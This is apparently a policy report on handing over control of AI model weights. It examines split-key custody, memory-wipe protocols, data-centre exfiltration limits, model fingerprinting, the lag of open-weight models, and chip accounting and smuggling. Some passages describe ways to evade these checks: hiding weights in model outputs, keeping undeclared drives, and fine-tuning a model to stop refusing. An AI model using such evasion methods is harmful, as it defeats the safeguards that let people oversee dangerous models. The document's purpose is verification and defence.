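Release is also hard to reverse. Once three custodians restore the key, whoever controls the machine that decrypts the file could copy the unencrypted weights. Escrow itself creates new copies, which is why *Proof of retention* recommends leaving the file where it is and having the holder prove possession.

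### Who has proposed split custody

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes the most specific political proposal. The United States and eight other founding members would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founder, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

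Two-thirds of the nine founders is six, so the eight others could open the weights without the United States, and any four founders could block a release. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres, half of which would be on its soil, and running the finished system alone. Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

A project that trains its own model can apply these rules before any finished weights exist, which isn't possible when an existing model is handed over. But Forethought proposes contracting the training out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Unless the encryption also covered training, those companies' staff would have the unencrypted weights first.

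Ordinary encryption protects a model only in storage, because the model must be decrypted before it can be used. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) surveys ways to share control of a working model so that nobody can train or run it unless all the parties agree. In model splitting, each party holds a different subset of the weights. In secure multi-party computation, the parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The last two methods add a great deal of computation, which is a serious obstacle for a frontier model.

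Simple splitting takes fewer resources but can leak the model over time. If a model runs as a chain of stages on different participants' machines, and participants sometimes switch stages, one that has held every stage could assemble the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) addresses this by changing the weights between time steps so that pieces from different times do not fit together, while the chain as a whole still gives the same answers. As a toy example, one stage could double the numbers it passes on while the next halves them, and the factor could change every hour. The aim is to let participants charge for access to a model that none of them can extract. However, participants who pooled their pieces from the same moment would still have a working model. An outsider who joined might also use what it learned to train an equivalent model.

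*Reclaiming “Open AI”* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer can give open access to a model and still control it and earn money from it. One way is to publish most of the model but withhold a small part that it cannot run without. A custodian could hold that part, but a former owner who once had the complete model may have kept a copy of it.

### Wiping a known machine

Engineers can prove the narrower claim that a particular device no longer holds its old contents. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, trace the method to a scheme from 2010. The verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. The device must then compute a keyed hash of the data, using the last few bits as the key. It can't start until those bits arrive, and by then the rest of the data has overwritten the old contents.

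Filling a terabyte this way takes 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link, as long as it would take to steal a terabyte of data over the same link. Filling a storage system of 100 petabytes (100,000 terabytes) would take two and a half years over one such link. Some later schemes avoid the traffic by sending the device a short number, from which it has to compute enough data to fill its memory.

The device can cheat by forwarding the random data to a second machine, which computes the answer while the old contents stay on the device. Most schemes therefore assume that the device can't communicate with anyone else during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that the test can still work if outside communication is possible but slow. The verifier times the device's replies, and a device that used a second machine would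 reply too late. A data centre is a bad place to rely on this, because its machines are connected by fast links.

Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven such protocols on three small microcontrollers, chips of the kind used in household gadgets. The protocols were practical, though they could take several seconds on slow devices. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory, and a terabyte is more than two million times that. Because the protocols are meant to remove malicious software, they are not designed to stop a laboratory from recovering traces of old data from the hardware. Shredding the drives is simpler if the old owner can spare them.

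A developer that has always encrypted its stored weights can destroy the key instead of the files, which makes every backup useless at once, including any that have been forgotten. But the key is itself a small file, and nobody can prove that no copy of it exists.

Repeated wipes could also stop an operator from building up a hidden store of data on machines the verifier knows about. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) suggests combining the wipes with limits on communication. It notes that an operator could evade scheduled wipes by using undeclared hard drives, so inspectors would have to open some servers to check for them.

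Random inspection works well against widespread cheating. If 5% of servers contain a hidden drive, opening 59 servers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But someone who wants to keep a copy of the weights needs only one drive. If it is in one of 1,000 servers, opening 59 gives about a 6% chance of finding it, and inspectors would have to open 950 to reach 95%. The cheater also has good reason to keep the drive outside the servers, where these inspections would not find it.

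### Limiting what can leave

If the weights never leave a guarded building, nobody has to search for them elsewhere. MIRI's study describes how to restrict the flow of data from a data centre whose owner can't be trusted. The verifier monitors the declared fibre links and suppresses every other route with metal enclosures, filters, jammers and inspections. The design allows a few kilobits per second of secret communication, because that is too slow to be of much use and blocking it would make the defences much more expensive.

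MIRI calculates that copying out a model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, would take over three years at 5 kilobits per second. The other entries below are calculated the same way.

| Speed of the leak | 70 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kilobits per second | 3.5 years | 51 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 6.5 days | 3 months |
| 1 gigabit per second | 9 minutes | 2.2 hours |
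| 10 gigabits per second | 1 minute | 13 minutes |

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between 0.1% and 0.5% of the price of the racks they protect, not counting guards and inspections. The design came out of three weeks of research and exists only on paper. MIRI expects that governments would want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before trusting the design.

Small leaks can add up, so the verifier needs a limit on leakage for the whole site as well as for each group of racks inside a protected boundary. In MIRI's example, each group has eight racks, and a large site has many such groups. If 100 of them each leaked 5 kilobits per second to the outside, and each sent a different part of the same model, 70 billion weights would leak in 13 days.

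A party that already has an older version of the weights outside may need to send out only the changes made by further training. Developers can sometimes store these changes as a small add-on to the original weights. Sending out a one-gigabyte add-on at 5 kilobits per second would take under three weeks.

The monitored links are a more obvious route. Serving customers can take several gigabits per second for each group of racks, and an operator could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Re-running a sample of requests would help, because an answer with hidden data would usually differ from the one the model should have given. The verifier would also have to block or inspect large file transfers, including legitimate ones, such as sending a finished model to another data centre.

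All of these limits have to be in place before there are weights to steal. If the verifier installs them on the day of the handover, they protect the custodian's copy from then on, but the developer has already had months or years to copy the weights at full speed. Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring the data centre closely. They list protecting weights against theft among the measures whose development has to start early.

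### Recognising a copy in use

A verifier that can't find a hidden copy might still recognize its output. One method is to fingerprint the model by training it to give odd replies to secret questions, which the verifier can then put to any suspicious service. If an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the expected reply to each question, and the questions are independent, its chance of matching on five questions is one in 10¹⁵.

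Watermarks work on ordinary text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two at each step, and the software that picks the next token slightly favours one half. Text from other sources should use the favoured half about 50% of the time. If a passage of *T* tokens contains *G* favoured ones, the distance from chance, in standard deviations, is

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

For 240 favoured tokens out of 400, *z* is 4, which ordinary text would reach about once in 30,000 passages.

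Neither method is much use against a former owner. The custodian can plant fingerprints only in the copy it receives, so a copy the developer kept from before the transfer won't contain them. If the developer planted the fingerprints during training, it knows which questions reveal them and can block those questions. Serving software adds the usual kind of watermark, so anyone with the raw weights can run the model without it. For fingerprints to work against the developer, the verifier would have to plant them secretly during the original training run, and the developer would have to let an outsider alter its model in ways it couldn't inspect. Even then, a holder who suspected this could train the model further or have another model rephrase every answer.

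The token-matching test by Karvonen and colleagues relies on the model's natural output patterns, so nothing has to be planted in the model beforehand. But the test requires both the prompt and the response, and text found in circulation rarely comes with its prompt.

There is a further difficulty if the custodian also serves the model to the public, since its copy and the stolen one write the same way. The custodian would have to search its own logs for the suspicious text. If it had logged every answer, and the text strongly matched the model but appeared nowhere in the logs, that would be good evidence of a second copy. (Customers edit what they get, so the match would rarely be exact.)

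All of this works only if the holder lets someone else see the model's output. A company that secretly sold access to an old model would run a real risk of exposure, but an intelligence service could use one on its own machines to look for software flaws without letting outsiders query it or see what it produced. In a treaty, the parties under suspicion are states, which are also the most likely to use a copy privately.

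### Custody from the first day of training

Most of these difficulties arise because verification starts late. Suppose instead that an outside body has watched the weights since training began. The weights have existed only at a few known sites, few people can access them, and every access is recorded in a log that the developer can't edit. The verifier can then check the log and the points where data can leave those sites, which is a finite task, rather than search the world for copies.

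How much the log helps depends on when it starts. If the initial suspicion is again 20%, and a complete log would expose a secret copy 80% of the time (an illustrative figure), a clean log lowers the suspicion to just under 5%. If the log covers only half the period in which someone could have made the copy, and the copying was equally likely at any time, the suspicion falls only to 13%. In practice it would fall less, because anyone who wanted a secret copy and knew that logging was about to start would make the copy first.

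An 80% chance is also optimistic for the logs developers keep today. Servers read the weights whenever they load a model, and the log entry for an ordinary load can look the same as the entry for the first step of a theft. The log therefore has to record where the data went next, and the routes by which data can leave need monitoring as a check on the log. If the weights have few holders, the entries are easier to review, and the people who would know of a copy are easier to identify and interview.

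Good records of the developer's conduct don't rule out theft by someone else. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. An honest developer could therefore hand over everything it has while a foreign intelligence service keeps a copy the developer never knew about. If a government is handing over control, the agencies that would protect the weights from foreign spies are also the ones its rivals suspect of keeping a copy.

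This kind of custody can't be applied retroactively to models that developers have already trained and installed in many data centres. Negotiators could treat those models as possibly copied and write the strict rules for the next model, with the outside body in place before training starts. The old copies would still matter while they stayed close to the frontier.

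## How long withheld weights stay dangerous

Verifiers could easily miss a hidden copy of the weights, so the value of a transfer depends partly on how long such a copy stays dangerous. Relative danger is the advantage the copy gives its holder over everyone else, and it falls as the custodian's models improve. Absolute danger is the harm someone could do with the copy regardless of what models other people have, for example by breaking into hospital computers or using it to help build a biological weapon. It falls only as defences improve.

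Suppose a withheld model can exploit a flaw in a widely used program. When the custodian trains a better model, the holder of the old one loses its lead. But the attack still works until somebody fixes the flaw and users install the fix.

### How quickly a frozen model loses its lead

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

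Suppose someone had secretly kept a copy of GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150, the highest at the time. By late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had reached almost 162, and anyone could download Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scored 151. So for less than nine months, the copy would have given its holder something the public didn't have.

Open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.6, are models whose developers publish the weights. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured how far these models trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three in their group's October 2025 estimate. It grows to six months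 if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

They also found an average gap of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the stricter figure is probably the better guide to when a withheld copy stops giving its holder an unusual capability. More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

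The true lag may be longer. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of the difference may come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so a party that kept back an unreleased model would start with a longer lead than these figures suggest.

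Running a given level of capability also takes less hardware over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

### The lag in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. It got as far in a 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

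AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The result also doesn't show whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. By October 2026 the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it six to seven months behind, using a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking.

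These lags led some commentators to conclude that restricting a dangerous model achieves little. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two months later, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had caught up with it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) disagreed, judging GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In a joint test by CAISI and AISI, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not carry out the hardest kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had warned that how far open-weight models lagged in the past did not predict whether they would match the unusually large jump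 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

By November the gap looked smaller on another test, in which the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated networks. A restricted OpenAI model met 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. A copy of Mythos Preview withheld in April would probably have kept some of its lead through the summer and less of it by the end of the year.

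### How quickly defences improve

Once a public model matches a withheld copy, the copy no longer gives its holder an advantage, but it can still do as much harm. AISI therefore describes the lag before public models catch up as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before everyone has similar abilities.

Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Each flaw they fixed made every model a little less dangerous, including any hidden copy. A paper summarized by Mediafax looked at 13 large American firms with early access. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison group of Chinese firms, but only about 40% more than expected from a group of 26 large firms outside China. The smaller figure is probably closer to the model's effect because the 26 firms are more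 like the 13, but Anthropic chose the 13, which may have biased both estimates.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they have the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the updated browser reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

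A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 strained emergency responders. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were fixing flaws. But he expected the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Vaccines and disease surveillance can take years to improve, so a model that gave real help with a biological weapon could stay dangerous long after better models had replaced it.

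The holder of a copy can also use abilities that the public version of the model blocks. For instance, SecureWorld reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as its restricted counterpart but passes high-risk security questions to a safer model. Someone with the weights could run the model without that filter. According to AISI, a holder can often train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

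### Improving the copy in secret

A holder can keep training the model. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 at finding software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at developing attacks. Targeted training can therefore bring a model up to the frontier in one skill while leaving it behind in others. A former owner with a better starting model could do the same.

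The copy can also be used for distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an older one's answers. Companies that sell access to a model can watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, but nobody is watching someone who runs the weights privately. Distillation may not pass on everything, though. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest attacks.

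The largest potential effect is on research. If AI does a share *a* of the research work, and does it *s* times as fast as people would, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast, because people still do the other half at the old speed. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. A large speedup therefore requires AI to do almost everything, including deciding which experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

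AI can already do much of the programming. AISI found that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%, and newer models are more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to improve much further. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI far more capable than people would arrive in 2030 unless governments intervened.

The capabilities index provides some evidence against a large effect so far. From September 2024 to June 2026 the frontier advanced in roughly a straight line, even though models became much better at programming. If they had doubled the pace of research, the line would probably have curved upwards. Progress did accelerate earlier, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but Epoch AI points out that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which is another plausible explanation.

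This evidence is indirect. AI may have sped up research while the remaining problems became harder, which would also produce a straight line. Equal steps on the index may not represent equal amounts of research, and data to mid-2026 can't show an effect that began later.

A secret project would also have trouble testing its ideas. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, but did not explain the figure. If that is roughly right, a thousand AIs doing research with few chips would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

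### How many copies a hidden cluster could run

A drive in a safe does nothing until its owner finds chips. To see how much a hidden cluster would add, take these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of the cluster (invented) | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Size of the model | 753 billion weights, about 40 billion of them used for each token |
| Work per token, at two operations per weight used | 8 × 10¹⁰ operations |
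| Top speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| Share of that speed achieved when producing text | 10% |
| Speed of each copy | 50 tokens per second |

The model's size is that of GLM-5.2, as given in *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026). Each chip could produce

10¹⁵ × 0.10 / (8 × 10¹⁰) = 1,250 tokens per second.

The cluster could then produce 12.5 million tokens per second, enough for 250,000 copies working at once. If the chips achieved only 2% of their top speed, the cluster could run 50,000 copies.

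These copies could share weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 753 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 chips could hold one set of weights and run 400 copies from it, with about 1.3 gigabytes left per copy for the text it is working on. Long documents can need several times as much, which would reduce the number of copies.

On the same assumptions, 160 chips, which would fit in 20 ordinary servers, could run 4,000 copies. A holder who wants to attack only a few targets needs even less computing power. AISI estimated that a network attack run of 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices.

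Chips can't run copies of the model while they are being used for training. According to Edwards and Emberson's data, training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their top speed, the 10,000 chips would need 17 days for that much computation. Further training of a finished model could take much less computation. A holder with no chips therefore faces a serious obstacle, but one with a few thousand could both use the copy and improve it.

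### If the frontier stops moving

The strongest reason to expect a withheld copy to become unimportant is that other models will surpass it. That assumes other developers keep improving their models, but governments might want a transfer of control so they can slow AI down. *AI 2040*, for example, recommends that the American and Chinese governments impose a ten-year delay on AI that far exceeds human ability.

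The top score on Epoch AI's index barely moved for almost a year after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) singled out GPT-4's record run at the top. A secret copy of GPT-4 would have matched the best public model throughout that time.

A simple formula shows how much the pace matters. Let *m* be how far behind the copy must fall, in index points, before its holder no longer has a useful advantage. Let *c* be the custodian's yearly progress and *h* the holder's. The copy stays relatively dangerous for

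*m* / (*c* − *h*) years,

provided that the custodian is moving faster. Take *m* as 8 points, the recent gap between open and closed models. Suppose the holder either leaves the copy alone or improves it by 5 points a year, an invented rate slightly below the old pace for models without reasoning.

| Custodian's progress | Copy left unchanged | Copy improved by 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (recent rate) | 7 months | 11 months |
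| 6 points a year (slowdown) | 16 months | 8 years |
| None (pause) | Indefinitely | Indefinitely, with a growing lead |

If AI progress continues at the recent rate, secret training extends the useful life of a withheld copy by about four months. In a slowdown, it extends that life from 16 months to eight years. In a complete pause, the holder would be 8 index points ahead of the custodian after about 19 months. The index measures general ability, not danger, so the exact times matter less than the differences between the three scenarios.

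A withheld copy that is only as capable as the custodian's model could still give its holder a large advantage over a rival that gave up all its models. Even if neither side has cheated, each could suspect the other of keeping weights, which could make a pause unstable. The suspicion would matter more each year that the official frontier stood still. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion raised a similar problem about a very efficient new algorithm. If the American and Chinese governments both knew it, each could run it without the other finding out.

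How long withheld weights stay dangerous depends on what the agreement slows. *AI 2040* would hold back better algorithms and let progress come mostly from more compute, so the official frontier would still advance. Some participants preferred to restrict compute and let algorithms improve. Old weights would then lose value faster as newer methods produced better models, but those methods would also make hidden chips more useful.

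A pause would also have to cover open-weight developers. If they kept developing models, those models would soon match the hidden copy and then surpass the custodian's, which would end the pause in practice.

The absolute danger from withheld weights can still fall during a pause in training, because the custodian can use its existing models to find and fix software flaws, and governments can work on vaccines. A long pause is therefore less worrying when the withheld model is mainly good at hacking than when it can help with weapons that have no quick defence.

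### When one missed copy defeats the transfer

One missed copy could defeat a transfer meant to begin a long pause, if the holder has enough chips to run it and people who can train it further. It could also defeat a transfer meant to keep everyone from using a particular ability, such as serious help with biological weapons. A few servers might be enough for that kind of misuse, and the custodian's later progress would help only if it led to better defences.

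A missed copy of the weights would be much less dangerous if the custodian kept improving its models at the recent rate and defenders used the time to fix what the old model could exploit. It would also add little danger if public models could already do the same things, or if the holder could not own or rent many chips without someone noticing.

Negotiators who want a pause could make withheld copies less dangerous by delaying it until the custodian has taken control and trained one more generation of models under strict custody. At 14 points a year, seven months of work would put every copy made before the transfer about 8 points behind on the first day of the pause. The holder could still catch up by training in secret, but at 5 points a year that would take 19 months, which would give verifiers more time to find the chips. The drawback is that a more capable model would then exist, and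 the custodian would have to make sure that nobody copied it.

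## Counting the chips and finding those not declared

A hidden copy of the weights is of little use without chips to run it. Chips are much easier to account for than files, partly because very few companies can make them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how narrow the supply chain is. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model's weights while it runs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

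A fairly small number of plants make AI chips, so a verifier could put inspectors in them and record every new chip as it leaves. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this would work today. If it didn't, governments could stop production, because there are so few plants to close. They also think nobody could build a secret plant for frontier chips in the next few years.

The suppliers' books can be checked against one another. At 80 gigabytes each, two million H100s need 160 petabytes of memory. If the memory makers' books showed 168 petabytes shipped for H100s (an invented figure), the extra 8 petabytes would be enough for 100,000 more chips. Packaging might have spoiled some of that memory, but the packager would have to produce the spoiled parts or the records of them.

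Factory inspectors can't help with chips that left years ago. The verifier has to reconstruct what happened to those chips from sales records and then check in person.

### The chip balance

Chip inventory reconciliation means comparing the chips that should exist with the chips that inspectors find:

unaccounted for = (made + bought) − (sold + scrapped + found).

Inspectors used this method on South Africa's uranium. A verifier can draw up the balance for one company, one country or the whole world. For the whole world, purchases and sales cancel out. Each term in the balance needs its own records.

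| Term | Records needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Factory output, packaging records, memory shipments | Factories outside the agreement |
| Bought | Invoices, customs entries, the maker's delivery lists | Purchases through intermediaries |
| Sold | Contracts, shipping papers, the buyer's own entry for the same chips | Buyers who can't be traced |
| Scrapped | Failure reports, warranty returns, witnessed destruction | Working chips listed as dead |
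| Found | Inspectors' counts, with serial numbers | Chips counted twice at different sites |

Small percentages matter here, as they did with plutonium. If a country has two million chips and the balance is off by 1%, 20,000 chips are unaccounted for. At 1.3 kilowatts each, counting their share of the server and cooling, they would draw about 26 megawatts. If each were as powerful as an H100, they could run about half a million copies of the model in the earlier example.

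Nobody has publicly reconciled a whole country's AI chips, but there is a smaller case. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip) between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed servers at several sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. With no recorded sales or scrap, the balance is

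136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000.

More than a third of the imported chips were unaccounted for. Epoch AI includes them in its table of allegedly diverted chips, but its range for how many reached China starts at zero. The arithmetic alone can't show whether the chips were in China, in a warehouse or in servers that nobody had catalogued yet.

### Checking serial numbers

Inspectors can test a declaration by picking serial numbers from it at random and asking to see the chips. About 300 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding an error if 1% of the entries are wrong, however long the declaration is. But the test can't detect chips left off the list. Suppose a company has two million chips, truthfully declares 1,980,000 of them, and leaves out the other 20,000. Every check will succeed, however many the inspectors make.

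Inspectors do better to start from somebody else's list. If the manufacturer's records give the serial numbers of all two million chips it delivered, inspectors can draw 300 and ask the company to show them each chip. The omitted chips are 1% of this list, so inspectors again have a 95% chance of asking for at least one of them.

Smaller hidden stocks take more draws to detect. If the company has hidden 1,000 chips out of two million, 300 draws have only a 14% chance of including one. Reaching 95% takes about 6,000 draws, which is still a manageable number of chips to inspect.

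A missing chip gives inspectors a specific question to ask, but it doesn't prove cheating, because the company may have sold the chip or thrown it away. If one chip in a sample of 300 is missing, inspectors have reason to sample several thousand more.

Inspectors can also pick chips from the server racks and look for them in the declaration. This catches unlisted chips at declared sites but not at undeclared ones. All of these checks assume that nobody can put one chip's serial number on another, which is one reason to want chips with built-in proof of identity.

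### Resale, smuggling and scrap

A sale moves a chip from one company's balance to another's, so the balances are correct only if both companies record the sale. Smugglers have a good reason not to record theirs, and the trade in banned chips is the best available evidence of how many chips can disappear from the records.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI collected court cases and press investigations and found allegations covering almost 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that was sending them on to China. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

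Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling investigators and journalists had missed. It assumed they had detected between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total depends more on this guess than on anything else in the calculation. If every allegation were true, 300,000 detected chips would mean 375,000 in total at an 80% detection rate and 3 million at 10%.

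As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the total by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

| Estimate of compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From chips leaving lawful channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From dealers' sales in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

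The two estimates overlap a good deal, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't fully independent because both rely on journalists' reporting and include some of the same cases. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also cited reports that smugglers had moved tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024.

Customs data can also point to undeclared chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as differences in how the two countries classify goods, but a verifier would want this one explained.

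The authorities can follow individual shipments as well. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reported that US officials hid location trackers in selected shipments they suspected were going to China. Trackers can produce good evidence against a particular smuggler, but they are little help in estimating how many chips are smuggled in total.

The government of the country where smuggled chips end up may know about them. Many are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, and a full Chinese declaration would include them. But the maker's records would still list them under some other buyer, so a verifier couldn't use either set of records to confirm the other.

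Broken chips cause a similar problem, because a dishonest owner could report working chips as dead and move them elsewhere. If 3% of a country's two million chips failed each year, for example, 60,000 would leave the balance annually, three times the 1% error in the earlier example. The obvious remedy is to make owners keep dead chips until inspectors have checked them and watched them being destroyed. Inspectors would have only the paperwork for chips that went to a recycler before the agreement.

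### Rented chips and chips made at home

Rented chips stay on the cloud provider's books, so the provider can account for every chip even while a former owner of the AI uses some of them to run a secret copy. The amount of rented compute could be large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post, tries to bound how much Chinese companies could be renting from American providers and arrives at a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is about equal to Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute. The post's main conclusion is that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real amount.

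Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it and how much. A verifier would therefore need the providers' customer records as well as their chip counts.

Chips that a country makes for itself don't appear in export records. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. To count the Huawei chips, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and China would presumably want the same access to Nvidia's and TSMC's records. The count of chips made therefore depends on politics more than the short list of manufacturers suggests.

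A declaration should give the number of each type of chip, with its memory, and leave the conversion to a common unit to the verifier, because a converted total can understate how useful the chips are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers purchased about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. They come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, because the unit measures arithmetic speed and the H20 is slow by that measure. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than an H100 at running a finished model. Someone who kept a copy of the weights and only wants to run it would find 1.5 million H20s far more useful than the converted figure suggests.

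### How many of the world's chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much of the world's stock outsiders can already trace.

| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

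The shares don't add up exactly because of rounding. The chip counts are probably in H100-equivalents, not individual chips, since the blog post on cloud rentals uses Epoch AI's data and gives nearly the same totals in that unit.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

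The bound assumes that the recorded owners still have their chips, and there are reasons to doubt this. Megaspeed would have counted as the known owner of all 136,000 chips it imported. The table's figure for China also looks too low. Epoch AI says that the 300,000 chips in its smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made at home, which puts that total at a little over 1.1 million. The table attributes almost exactly this number to China, so it probably leaves out the smuggled chips, some of which may still be listed under their first buyers.

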